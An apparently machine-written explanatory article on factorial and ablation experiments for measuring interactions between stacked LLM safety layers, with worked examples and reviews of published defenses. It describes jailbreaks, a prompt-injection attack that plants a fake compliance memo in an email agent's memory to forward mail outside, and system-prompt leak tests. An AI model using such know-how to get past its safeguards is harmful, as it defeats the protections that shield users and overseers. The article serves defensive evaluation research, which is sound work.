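# Factorial and ablation designs for detecting interactions between AI safety layers

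## Safety layers and what an interaction between them is

Companies that deploy large language models usually combine several protections against misuse. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters and classifiers that can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Each of these protections is a safety layer, and a system's layers, in their fixed order, form its stack. A factorial experiment runs the system with different combinations of layers turned on and off and compares how often attacks succeed. An ablation experiment starts with the complete system, removes a component and measures what changes. Researchers need these experiments because testing each layer alone doesn't show whether two layers together protect as well as their separate results suggest.

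### The layers a request passes through

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's defenses. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compares 19 attacks and 15 defenses, and divides the defense of a model into six stages, from its training to the last check on its answer.

Refusal training happens before deployment. The developer continues to train the model until it declines harmful requests, so the protection is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A safety prompt is a much simpler measure, a fixed text that the system adds to every conversation to instruct the model to decline harmful requests. An input filter checks the user's text with a statistical test that needs little computation. One well-known kind, the likelihood filter, uses a language model to measure how improbable the wording is and rejects gibberish, which stops a family of automated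 attacks that append nonsense strings to a request.

A guard model is a second language model trained to classify text against a written safety policy. It responds to the meaning of the text, unlike the filter, which responds to odd wording. A probe is a small classifier that works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt, rather than on the text. It looks for the pattern that harmful prompts tend to produce. Output checks run last, and usually consist of a guard model that receives the request and the finished answer together and blocks the pair if it is harmful. In some systems, another model revises the answer instead.

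Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven such mechanisms around two small open models, running the tests that need less compute first. Suppose a user of a similar stack asks for a message that would trick bank customers into giving up their passwords, and presents the request as part of a story about a novelist doing research. The text is ordinary English, so the likelihood filter lets it pass. A probe then scores the activations, but the story may have moved the score into the range typical of harmless prompts. Next, the guard model classifies the request. If it blocks the request, the user gets a refusal and the main model writes nothing. Otherwise, the system adds the safety prompt and the main model starts to answer, though refusal training can still make it decline. If the model complies, the output check can withhold its answer.

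An attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer. The order of the layers also matters, because a safety prompt changes the answers that the output check receives, and a layer that rewrites the user's text changes the input to every layer after it. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat the same seven components in another order as a different system, whose results cannot be inferred from those of the first.

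### What the experiments count

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. Experimenters typically take a fixed set of harmful requests, called behaviors, and use an attack to phrase each one in one or more ways. Luo and Han used a public set of 100 behaviors and counted the attack as successful on a behavior if any attempt within a fixed number of queries succeeded. This gives a figure at least as high as the average over attempts. Two success rates are comparable only if they were counted the same way.

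A layer with a high block rate may add little protection if most of the attacks it blocks would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak refusal training, and a probe in the middle of the network blocked 89% of them. But the probe lowered attack success only from 7% to 3%, because the model rarely gave harmful answers to these requests even without it.

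The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that get no answer. Here too, one layer is enough to block a request, so every added layer is another chance to refuse a harmless one. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each layer that had an adjustable threshold to block 1% of an outside collection of ordinary instructions. The full stack nevertheless had a false refusal rate of 83%, where measurements of the layers one at a time had implied 60%. Their harmless test prompts were close in wording or subject to harmful requests, and ordinary traffic would presumably be refused less often. But both figures come from the same prompts, so the gap between them is a first sign that a stack can behave differently from what separate measurements of its layers imply.

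### Four success rates and one interaction

The smallest experiment that can detect an interaction has two layers and four configurations, a configuration being one setting of the stack with each layer either on or off. Take an invented system with a safety prompt and an output check, and let the same 1,000 attack attempts run against each configuration. With neither layer on, 80% of the attempts succeed. With only the safety prompt on, 50% succeed, and with only the output check on, 40%. With both on, 38% succeed. (Real rates carry sampling error; these are exact.)

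The marginal effect of a layer is the change from switching it on while the other layers stay in a stated setting. The safety prompt has two marginal effects. It lowers attack success from 80% to 50% (−30 percentage points) when the output check is off, and from 40% to 38% (−2 points) when the check is on. The output check lowers attack success by 40 points without the prompt and by 12 points with it.

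A layer's main effect is the average of its marginal effects over all settings of the other layers, which is −16 points for the prompt and −26 for the check. This average can differ from the layer's effect in every actual configuration. The prompt's effect is −30 points without the output check and −2 points with it, so a company that already runs the check will see only the 2-point reduction.

The interaction is the amount by which one layer's effect changes when the other layer is switched on. It is a difference of differences:

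(both on − output check only) − (safety prompt only − neither) = (38 − 40) − (50 − 80) = +28 points

Starting from the output check gives the same result, since −12 minus −40 is also +28. The interaction belongs to the pair and has no owner. A positive sign here means that more attacks succeed than the two separate effects would predict. If each layer kept its full effect in the other's company, attack success would fall by 30 and then by 40 points, to 10%, and 38% is 28 points above that. (The prediction of 10% belongs to the percentage-point scale; a scale of proportions gives another one.)

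Now hold the first three rates at 80%, 50% and 40%, and let only the fourth vary.

| Attack success with both on | Effect of the prompt when the check is on | Effect of the check when the prompt is on | Interaction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30 | −40 | 0 | no interaction |
| 2% | −38 | −48 | −8 | synergy |
| 38% | −2 | −12 | +28 | redundancy |
| 47% | +7 | −3 | +37 | interference |

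Synergy means that the layers together protect more than predicted under no interaction. For example, the safety prompt might lead the model to restate each request in plain words before answering, which could let the output check catch disguised requests it would otherwise miss. Redundancy means that the layers together protect less than predicted because they stop the same attacks.

Interference occurs when one layer makes another work worse on inputs it would otherwise have handled. The interaction has the same sign as in redundancy, but the mechanism is different. For example, the safety prompt might lead the model to surround its harmful answers with warnings and disclaimers, causing the output check to mistake those answers for harmless text. In the last row, the company would do better to remove the prompt, since the output check alone holds attack success to 40%. The prompt's main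 effect hides this because, averaged over both settings of the output check, the prompt still appears to lower attack success by 11.5 points.

The 47% shows interference because overlap alone cannot produce it. If the prompt did not change the check's decisions, the check would stop every attempt it stops when used alone, and attack success could not rise above 40%. Below 40%, the four rates are ambiguous. A result of 38% is consistent with two layers that stop mostly the same attacks, but equally consistent with two layers that would have stopped different attacks if the first had not caused the second to miss some. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to know which attempts each configuration stopped, as well as how many.

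### Failing on different inputs

The usual argument for stacking layers is that if one misses an attack, another may catch it. This is true only to the extent that the layers fail on different inputs. Counting attempts in the invented example shows why we can't tell whether they do from each layer's separate results.

Of the 800 attempts that succeed against the bare system, the safety prompt alone stops 300 and the output check alone stops 400. If neither layer alters the other's decisions, their combined effect depends on how many attempts both stop. With no overlap, the two layers together stop 700, and 100 attempts get through, or 10%. If the check also stops all 300 that the prompt stops, 400 get through, or 40%, and the prompt adds nothing. Any value in between is also possible. The individual gains are 30 and 40 points in all these cases, so two good marginal gains do not establish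 that the layers complement each other. On this scale, the interaction measures the overlap, so +28 points corresponds to 280 attempts that both layers stop. Overlap alone can never push attack success below 10%, so the synergy in the table requires one layer to change how the other performs.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer that overlaps with the first still lowers attack success whenever it blocks anything the first one admits. But the second layer also adds its own false refusals, which may be harder to justify if it lowers attack success by only 2 points after lowering it by 30 when tested alone.

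People have mostly assumed that real safety layers fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed trace this condition to older work on combining classifiers and on redundant components in engineering. They report that researchers in language-model security recommend stacking safeguards without having measured this for any pair, relying instead on the fact that the mechanisms look different. Their own block rates on Vicuna-7B suggest that this is weak evidence. The likelihood filter, which uses a text statistic, blocked every prompt that carried an optimized nonsense suffix and none of the plain harmful requests. The middle-layer probe, which reads activations, blocked 22% of the suffix prompts and 89% of the plain ones. The two layers seem complementary on those kinds of attack, but neither blocked any of a hundred jailbreaks written in fluent English.

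An interaction therefore depends on both the two layers and the particular set of attacks used to test them, and an attacker who adapts to the stack will change that set. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that, in every comparison precise enough to be conclusive, more attacks got through the whole stack than measurements of the separate layers had predicted.

### Where factorial experiments and ablation come from

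The method for measuring interactions is about a century old and comes from farming. John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert had already combined treatments factorially in the nineteenth century at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. The theory came from Ronald Fisher, a mathematician whom the station invited in 1919 to look through its records. In 1923 Fisher and his colleague Winifred Mackenzie published an analysis of potato varieties grown under different manures. According to Speed (1990), *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, their analysis contained the first published table that split the variation in a harvest into main effects and interactions. An interaction there means that the advantage of one potato variety over another depends on the manure.

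In 1926, Fisher's director, Russell, advised experimenters to ask only one question at a time. In the same journal that year, *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) argued that experimenters learn more from a well-planned set of questions than from a single one. Speed notes that Fisher could not then have pointed to a single experiment successfully designed and analyzed on his principles. Within a decade, his ideas had spread to experiments on sugar, rubber, tea and cotton. Yates (1937) wrote the practical manual, *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*, which defined factorial experiments as those that include all combinations of several sets of treatments.

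Industry was slower, and Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, complained that many engineers still learned to change one factor at a time. He compared this to testing a doe alone and then a buck alone to find out whether rabbits can breed. His industrial example was the bearing manufacturer SKF, whose engineers had planned eight production runs to test a cheaper cage, four with the old part and four with the new. The statistician Christer Hellstrand showed them how to vary two more factors, heat treatment and ring shape, within the same eight runs. The cage hardly mattered. Relative bearing life averaged 18 with neither of the other changes, 21 with the new heat treatment, 23 with the new ring shape and 106 with both. Each change alone added only 3 or 5, but the difference of differences is 80. SKF had made bearings of this type for decades without anyone finding this combination.

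Ablation entered AI separately. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, borrowed the word from biology, where it means removing part of an organism, for a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had designed every component of speech recognition systems but could not tell how much each contributed. Removing one was a way to find out, provided that the rest still ran without it. Software is well suited to this method. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) considered the field fortunate because its experimenters, much like physicists and chemists, control so many factors. Some early users of ablation were looking for interactions from the start. In the mid-1980s, the developers of a mechanical design program ran 125 experiments on different configurations of it, selectively removing components, because they had no other way to learn how the components affected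 one another.

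## What common ablation designs can and cannot estimate

Two layers have four configurations, and each further layer doubles the number, so the seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed built has 128. Most experimenters test only a handful, and that choice determines which effects they can calculate, however many attacks they send. Below, a run is one pass of the whole attack set against one configuration.

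### Five designs on one small stack

The table gives exact attack success rates for two versions of an invented stack with three layers: a safety prompt, a guard model on the input and an output check. The guard model stops the same attacks as the prompt in version A and the same attacks as the output check in version B.

| Layers on | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Prompt | 60% | 60% |
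| Guard model | 60% | 60% |
| Output check | 60% | 60% |
| Prompt and guard model | 60% | 40% |
| Prompt and output check | 40% | 40% |
| Guard model and output check | 40% | 60% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

Every rate here is a sum of terms. Let p, g and c be the changes in attack success from switching on the prompt, the guard model or the check alone. Let pg be the interaction of the prompt and the guard model while the check is off, and let pc and gc be the same for the other pairs. The last term, pgc, is the amount by which any of these pair interactions changes when the remaining layer is on. Then

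all three on = 80 + p + g + c + pg + pc + gc + pgc

Switching off a layer removes every term that contains its letter. The usual designs differ in which terms, or sums of terms, an experimenter can estimate.

| Design | Runs for k layers | Runs for six layers | What the three-layer version gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer alone, plus the bare system | k + 1 | 7 | p, g and c |
| Each layer removed from the full stack | k + 1 | 7 | for the prompt, p + pg + pc + pgc; likewise for the others |
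| Cumulative addition (here prompt, guard model, check) | k + 1 | 7 | p, then g + pg, then c + pc + gc + pgc |
| Each alone plus all together | k + 2 | 8 | p, g, c and the single sum pg + pc + gc + pgc |
| All subsets | 2^k | 64 | all seven terms separately |

Testing each layer alone gives −20 points for every layer in both versions, and no information about interactions at all.

Removing one layer from the full system measures its effect when all the other layers are present, which is what a company needs to know if it is thinking of dropping that layer. In version A, removing only the prompt leaves attack success at 40%, and so does removing only the guard model. An engineer who concludes that neither has any effect and removes both will raise attack success to 60%. The prompt's own effect of −20 points and its +20 interaction with the guard model cancel, so single removals can't distinguish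 a layer whose effect another layer duplicates from a layer with no effect.

In cumulative addition, the credit each layer gets depends on the order in which the layers are added. If the experimenter adds the prompt to version A before the guard model, the prompt gets credit for 20 points and the guard model for none. Adding the guard model first reverses this. Both tables would be correct, and the steps in each add up exactly to the total fall from 80% to 40%, so either one can look like a complete account of each layer's contribution. Three layers allow six orders, and six layers allow 720. The first layer added is always credited with its solo effect, and the last with its removal effect.

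Testing each layer alone and then all of them together looks like a test for interactions, and with two layers it is one, since those four runs are the whole factorial. With three layers, the five runs give the bare rate, p, g, c and the rate with everything on. Subtracting leaves

pg + pc + gc + pgc = 40 − (80 − 20 − 20 − 20) = +20

This is one equation with four unknowns. The whole +20 is pg in version A and gc in version B, yet all five measured rates are the same in both. The difference matters because dropping the prompt does no harm in version A but worsens the rate by 20 points in version B. Even a total of zero could hide large interactions. If pg were +20 and pc were −20, the full stack would exactly match the no-interaction prediction. With k layers, the design gives the sum of 2^k − k − 1 interactions, or 57 interactions for six layers.

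An experimenter can also combine the solo runs with the removal runs, which takes 2k + 2 runs for k layers. Subtracting a layer's solo effect from its removal effect then gives the sum of all interactions involving that layer. With three layers, the combined design has eight runs and is already the full factorial. With four, it covers 10 of the 16 possible subsets. Estimating main effects in the strict sense, averaged over every setting of the other layers, requires running all subsets unless the experimenter assumes that some interactions are zero.

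### What researchers run in practice

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) classifies how developers measured each layer's contribution in 19 layered defenses against prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, contains the attacker's instructions. For 16 of the defenses, the developers measured contributions by removing or isolating layers. The other three had no such measurement.

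Only one of the 16 development teams tested every subset of its layers, for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. By this report's count, four of the other teams tested layers both alone and combined, four built up the stack in steps, three tested layers only in isolation, three only removed layers, and one combined a standalone test with an internal ablation.

These counts are rough. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used a language model to help with the coding, checked its work themselves, and don't claim to have done a systematic review. Some designs labeled "each alone and combined" may also be complete factorials, if the defense has only two layers. One entry is a pair of firewalls, one on a tool's inputs and one on its outputs. If its developers also measured the undefended system, they can estimate the interaction. Still, most designs in this literature don't let anyone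 recover a particular interaction, even from the raw data.

Some developers also claim more for these designs than the algebra supports. Demirol and Aydogan, cited in Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, describe the component ablation of their defense, Spotlight-Guard, as isolating each layer's contribution. But removing a layer mixes its effect with all of its interactions. Removal is also ambiguous in seven of the 19 defenses, where an earlier layer sends a later one only the doubtful cases, because someone has to decide where those cases go when the later layer is removed.

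### Three experiments that look factorial

An experiment can cross several factors without combining any two safety layers. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) describes a fully crossed factorial of 5,040 trials on an attack against email agents. In the attack, a planted document disguised as a compliance memo instructs the agent to forward outgoing mail to an outside address. The agent saves this to its memory as a company rule and may obey it in a later session. Leong crossed nine open-weight models with seven conditions and two arms (attack and no attack), at 40 trials per cell. The seven conditions were no defense and six defenses used one at a time, so for the layers this is the "each alone" design repeated on nine models.

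The crossing does show how a defense's effect depends on the model. Prompt hardening, which adds four security rules to the system prompt, left attack success at 100% in seven models but cut it from 100% to 0% in an eighth model. Leong treats the eighth model's result as fragile because its behavior did not reproduce in a later environment. Only the Memory Sandbox, which removes the agent's tool for recalling saved facts, worked broadly, bringing attack success to 0% in eight of the nine models.

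At least one pair in this set, the sandbox and a filter on retrieved documents, is worth testing. In separate trials, three models got around the sandbox by retrieving the planted memo again, with success rates from 32.5% to 97.5%. A filter that catches the memo only some of the time might help more with the sandbox on, because a memo that slipped through once could no longer stay in memory for later use. This synergy is conjecture, and testing each defense alone can't confirm it. Crossing all six defenses would have taken 46,080 trials instead of 5,040 (own arithmetic), but testing a single pair needs only one extra condition.

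*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) did combine layers, using four small simulated chat services: one with no defenses, one with a filter that refuses known jailbreak phrases, one with budget controls (a length cap, a list of permitted models and a limit of five requests per second), and one with every defense. A scanner attacked each service and counted findings, meaning responses that showed a vulnerable behavior. The service with every defense also has a login on its list of tools and a scrubber for passwords and personal data, which neither single-defense service has, so the four services do not form the four-configuration experiment for two layers.

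The last column below is the difference of differences one would calculate by treating the four services as a factorial (own arithmetic).

| Kind of finding | No defenses | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Everything | Apparent interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +12 |
| System-prompt leak | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
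| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 | +9 |

The −6 for excessive agency is more likely due to the tool login than to synergy, because these findings are tool lists that anyone can open. It has the sign of synergy because neither defense removes any of the six findings alone, and together they seem to remove them all. If the filter and the budget controls without the extras would have left the six findings in place, the interaction in that row is 0 and the total is +15. The interaction calculated from the published totals is therefore probably too small by 6. Simulating a fifth service with only those two defenses would have settled this. Maiorano acknowledges that his design can't separate interactions from additive effects and that doing so would take a full factorial.

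The +12 for jailbreaks has a different problem, because the scanner sent its probes in quick succession from one address and the rate limit rejected jailbreak prompts because they followed a burst of other requests. In another test, Maiorano sent 60 attack prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit, and the budget controls blocked none of them. The apparent redundancy between the two defenses seems to come from the pace of the test, so it wouldn't exist against an attacker who sent prompts slowly.

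Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) use almost exactly the "each alone plus all together" design in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which offers this kind of testing. They put three secrets into a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker revise its prompts over up to 500 rounds. They tested the bare model, each of six defenses alone, all six together, and all six minus the output filter, which makes nine of 64 possible configurations (own arithmetic).

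The output filter blocks any answer that contains text from the system prompt. It leaked nothing when used alone, in three repeats of 500 rounds, and the full stack leaked nothing either. This is a floor effect, and the two configurations are indistinguishable because both rates are zero. It also makes the sum of interactions meaningless. The bare rate plus the filter's solo effect is already zero, and so is the full stack's rate, so the interactions must add up to the solo effects of the other five defenses with the sign reversed, whether those five help, duplicate or interfere with one another.

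The run without the filter is more informative. In that run, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, so the filter's removal effect is about half a percentage point, even though the filter alone stops every leak the experiment counts. Deep and colleagues also scored how much each answer gave away, from 0 to 1. Each of the other five defenses, used alone, allowed a leak of 0.9 or worse within 277 rounds. With all five on, the worst leak over 500 rounds was 0.10. Some combination of them therefore helps, but the experiment has no run with two, three or four of them on. Two of the five consist of security rules written into the prompt, in one case at both the start and the end, and it would be surprising if both defenses were necessary. To find out which of the five are needed, the experimenters would have to leave the filter off and test all 32 configurations of the others.

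### What frontier developers and institutes publish

OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection among GPT-6 Astra's protections against cyber misuse. The jailbreak tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) cover one configuration, the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI says they measure "one layer of robustness in our safety stack". For difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, the card adds a second configuration, with a safeguard that combines warning signs from across a user's conversations.

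Anthropic has published several comparisons with safeguards off and on. VentureBeat, citing the system card, reported that 31.5% of attempts to hijack a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, it reported 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, counting an attack as successful if any of 200 attempts got through. For its Chrome agent with Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 8.0% for the model only, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old and improved safeguards are two versions of one bundle, so this comparison also varies only one factor. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, evaluations include safeguards unless the text says otherwise. The card also reports that the company's chat product, whose system prompt contains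 safety instructions, handled harmful requests better than the model reached directly without a system prompt.

Government testers have attacked the stack as a whole. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that obtained prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. This establishes that the safeguards could fail together, but not which of them would have held without the others.

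Each of these tests has one or two on/off configurations, or three if versions of the same safeguards count separately, but estimating a single interaction requires four. The fall from 31.5% to 0.5% is the effect of a bundle of safeguards on a model that already has its refusal training. To learn whether the bundle and the training duplicate each other, Anthropic would also have to test a model that lacks the training, both with and without the safeguards. The Opus 5 card describes such a model, a "helpful-only" version made during training, which the company already uses to measure what the model could do in an influence campaign if it didn't refuse.

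## Deciding what it means to switch a layer off

To fill in the missing configurations, an experimenter has to build versions of a system that nobody deploys and decide how each version handles the requests that the absent layer would have judged. If the absent layer sees every request and can only block, it seems clear that requests should go on to the next layer. The right rule is less clear for a layer that judges only doubtful requests, and two experimenters who choose different rules for those requests can measure different interactions between the same two layers.

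### Allowed, blocked or passed on

Engineers already face this choice when a layer crashes. A system that fails open skips the broken layer and lets the request continue, while one that fails closed blocks the request. *Countermind* (2025) proposes a security architecture for language models that fails closed by default, and describes a third, degraded mode for when a noncritical component is lost.

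Failing closed makes a system less available. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate that checks the actions a language model orders a robot to take. The gate rejects an action if its signature is invalid, the mission has expired, or the policy checker throws an error. A robot that cannot act may also be dangerous, so the design allows a few emergency actions, such as stopping or returning to a safe position, under a separate policy.

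Switching off a layer can also pass its work to another layer. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, tested a system that monitors companies' AI agents. They removed its triage step and sent every event to the reasoning agent behind it, which is slower. Triage normally settles 40.7% of the tasks. Without it, the reasoning agent judges events it would never otherwise see, so the measured effect of triage also depends on how well the reasoning agent handles them.

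A hypothetical stack shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a screen sorts 1,000 attack attempts, all of which succeed against the bare model. It blocks 300, allows 400 and sends 300 doubtful ones to a guard model, which blocks 200 and allows 100. With both layers on, 50% of the attempts succeed. With the screen off, the guard model checks all 1,000 attempts but blocks only the same 200, so 80% succeed. With the screen on and the guard model off, nothing determines whether the 300 doubtful attempts are blocked or allowed.

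| Rule for doubtful attempts when the guard model is off | Attack success, screen only | Attack success, both on | Effect of the guard model when the screen is on | Interaction | Apparent reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow them | 70% | 50% | −20 | 0 | no interaction |
| Use a keyword list that blocks half | 55% | 50% | −5 | +15 | redundancy |
| Block them | 40% | 50% | +10 | +30 | interference |

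The screen and the guard model make the same decisions in every row. Under the blocking rule, the guard model seems to do harm because it releases some attacks by mistake. It is meant to release harmless requests that the screen found doubtful, and that benefit would appear in the false refusal rate, which the table leaves out.

### Four operations called ablation

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish four operations that researchers report as ablation. They sampled 19 defenses, and only ADR's developers fully state what happens to a layer's inputs when the layer is removed.

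Deletion switches a stage off and passes its inputs to whatever handles the rest. The change in results combines the effect of the stage's judgments with the effect of everything that exists only because of the stage, such as the rules for selecting its inputs and for handling those it leaves undecided. Substitution keeps the stage and its surrounding rules but replaces its answer with a constant, either always "malicious" or always "benign", so any change in results comes from the answers alone. Repair corrects a fault in the stage and changes nothing else, while transplant replaces the stage's classifier with a different one. Both test whether improving the stage improves the system.

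Substitution has a precedent in research on the internal workings of neural networks, where experimenters also remove components to see what they contribute. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace a component's output with whichever constant reduces performance least. They prove that no other replacement that removes the same information reduces performance less, and they attribute any loss beyond this minimum to misleading values that the replacement passes to the rest of the network. In a safety stack, a request that arrives marked "allowed" when no layer has judged it is a similar false signal.

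### One stage of a four-tier gateway

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş applied all four operations to BARBICAN, a gateway that inspects the calls a language model makes to external tools. It has four tiers: a set of text patterns, a comparison with known categories of attack, a calibrator that sets two thresholds, and an arbitrator, which is a small neural network that classifies inputs that score between the thresholds. The gateway fails closed, meaning it blocks any input still under review unless a release rule lets it through.

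The test set contained 12,500 malicious and 12,500 benign prompts. Of these, 7,453 reached the arbitrator, and 96.82% of those were malicious. The complete system released 12 of them, all malicious.

| Operation on the arbitrator | What happens to the inputs it would have judged | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, fail-open | The gateway allows them, subject to a later check | 674 |
| Deletion, fail-closed | They stay under review without a verdict | 135 |
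| Deletion, the gateway's own fallback | The gateway treats them as malicious | 12 |
| Substitution, always "malicious" | The gateway blocks them all | 12 |
| Substitution, always "benign" | The release rules decide | 140 |
| Repair | The corrected classifier judges them | 55 |
| Transplant | Prompt Guard 2, a stronger public classifier, judges them | 16 |

The fail-open definition attributes 673 detected attacks to the arbitrator. But most of that protection came from the rule that blocks unresolved inputs, which no longer applies once the gateway allows them. A later check blocks 6,767 of the 7,453 inputs again, and the other 686 get through (own arithmetic). The fail-closed deletion leaves the inputs under review, where one release rule lets some through without a verdict. Under the gateway's own fallback, deleting the arbitrator is the same as having it always answer "malicious", and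 all 12 changes are improvements.

Using a better classifier as the arbitrator made almost no difference. The original arbitrator had been running with a text-splitting setting meant for another family of models, and it ranked inputs worse than chance. Correcting the setting made it a useful classifier, but this changed only 55 decisions, 48 of them for the worse. When Prompt Guard 2 was the arbitrator, it correctly labeled 202 inputs benign, but the gateway released none of them. The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions when it replaced the semantic tier, which compares inputs with known attacks. That tier also helps determine which inputs go to review, so its scores can affect the outcome in more ways.

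### The most a stage can change

These results follow from a simple bound. Let B be the set of inputs that reach the stage. Let A be the part of B that the release rules let out if the stage answers "benign". For an input x in B, the gateway then behaves as follows:

release x if the verdict is "benign" and x is in A; otherwise block x

An input in B but outside A stays blocked whatever the verdict. Any two versions of the stage, v and w, can therefore produce different outcomes only for inputs in A:

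number of decisions on which v and w differ ≤ |A|

where |A| is the number of inputs in A. The two constant substitutions measure |A| exactly. Suppose the real stage releases a set R, which must lie inside A. Answering "malicious" every time blocks all of R and changes |R| decisions. Answering "benign" every time releases the rest of A and changes |A| − |R| decisions. The total is

|R| + (|A| − |R|) = |A|, or 12 + 140 = 152 for BARBICAN

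A similar argument limits the number of correct decisions a stage can add. Compared with a constant answer of "malicious", a classifier can improve the outcome only by releasing benign inputs, so its gain can't exceed the number of benign inputs in A. In BARBICAN that number was zero, so no classifier could have made more correct decisions there than a stage that always answered "malicious". Compared with the better of the two constant answers, the gain can't exceed the number of benign inputs or the number of malicious inputs in A, whichever is smaller.

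The bound assumes that the release rules use only the class of the verdict, that the stage doesn't affect inputs outside B, and that one input's outcome doesn't affect how the system handles later ones. BARBICAN breaks the last condition with a reputation rule, but this changed at most one decision in the runs on the arbitrator. Fail-open deletion can exceed the bound because it removes the inputs from review, where the release rules apply, which is how 674 decisions could change when A had only 152 members.

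### Where deletion and substitution disagree

To see whether this was specific to BARBICAN, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated another system from the stored scores of public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 sorted the same 25,000 prompts, and Llama Guard 3 classified the 3,541 doubtful ones, 47.75% of which were malicious. The release rule covered 2,009 inputs, of which 1,231 were benign. Fail-open deletion changed 2,253 decisions, while the two constants changed 1,288 and 721. In this system the estimates were of similar size, and the arbitrator made 519 more correct decisions than the better constant.

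They then moved the thresholds so that the arbitrator received different groups of 3,000 prompts. Once at least 97% of a group was malicious, no set of verdicts could add more than 80 correct decisions. Deletion can exaggerate or understate a stage's influence, depending on how much of the group the release rule covers. Fail-open deletion gave a figure more than nine times the substitution figure when the rule covered a tenth of the group, but only 0.24 to 0.68 times the substitution figure when it covered the whole group.

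A stage can receive a balanced mix of inputs and still have no influence. On a separate set of prompts, 43.65% of the inputs in BARBICAN's review band were malicious, but the release rules still blocked all 114 benign inputs that the transplanted classifier labeled correctly. In SafeHarness, a defense from another group, a text pattern flags a request before the language model judges it, and the model's verdict can't remove the flag.

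BARBICAN comes from Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's research group, and they chose which interventions to run. The group's generator also wrote 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. They released the records of each decision, and the results don't make their arbitrator look good, so bias toward their own system seems a smaller worry than whether the results generalize. BARBICAN has unusually strict release rules, so the 56-fold range between 12 and 674 may be far from typical. The bound doesn't depend on the prompts or the system, as long as its assumptions hold.

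Other layers can change A, which matters for a factorial experiment. Earlier in BARBICAN's development, its memory of known attacks still contained entries from the test set. The arbitrator then received 18,830 inputs, and A contained 4,735 of them, of which 3,309 were benign. After the developers cleaned the memory, A had about 150 members, none of them benign. This is a real interaction, because the contents of the memory determined whether the arbitrator could do any good. Fail-open deletion can hide such an interaction behind changes caused by the blocking rule. It can also create a false one, because any layer that sends more inputs to review gives that rule more to block, even if the arbitrator's verdicts never matter.

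### A definition of "off" for each kind of layer

The on and off settings of a layer should differ only in that layer, which is easy to get wrong. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how much four defenses against poisoned memories impair an AI agent in ordinary use. One defense drops untrustworthy memories before the agent reads them. In an earlier version of the work, it seemed to lower accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but the agent had also used a different model to answer questions whenever that defense was on. Changing the model without any defense lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. With the same model in both settings, the defense changed accuracy by +0.6 points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8).

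For a filter, guard model, probe or output check, the cleanest "off" setting is to let the layer run and record its verdict, but have the system proceed as if the verdict were "harmless". Later layers then receive the same input as if the layer had let the request through. The record also shows which attempts the layer would have stopped, which helps distinguish redundancy from interference. If the layer receives only doubtful requests, the experimenter should test it with the verdict fixed at "harmless" and again with it fixed at "harmful", and report the results separately. If its verdicts trigger anything besides a block, such as a rewritten prompt, the experimenter must decide whether that action stays on.

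A layer can also be off without anyone noticing. Bhowmik's earlier code treated a failed call to a defense as a verdict of "benign" or "trust", so the defense failed open in runs labeled "on". The corrected code stops the run instead. Researchers testing a deployed system might prefer to keep the company's rule for handling failed calls, but they should then count the failures in each configuration.

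To switch a safety prompt off, the experimenter should remove only the safety instructions from the system prompt. An empty prompt would also remove the assistant's role and other instructions. If prompt length might matter, replacing the safety instructions with neutral text of similar length is a useful extra control. The experimenter should also fix what the other layers read. Alotaibi and Ahmed computed their filter and probe scores under the model's default system prompt, so adding their safety prompt couldn't change those scores. If a probe read the model's activations with the safety prompt present, its verdicts could differ, and the experiment might find an interaction that their setup rules out.

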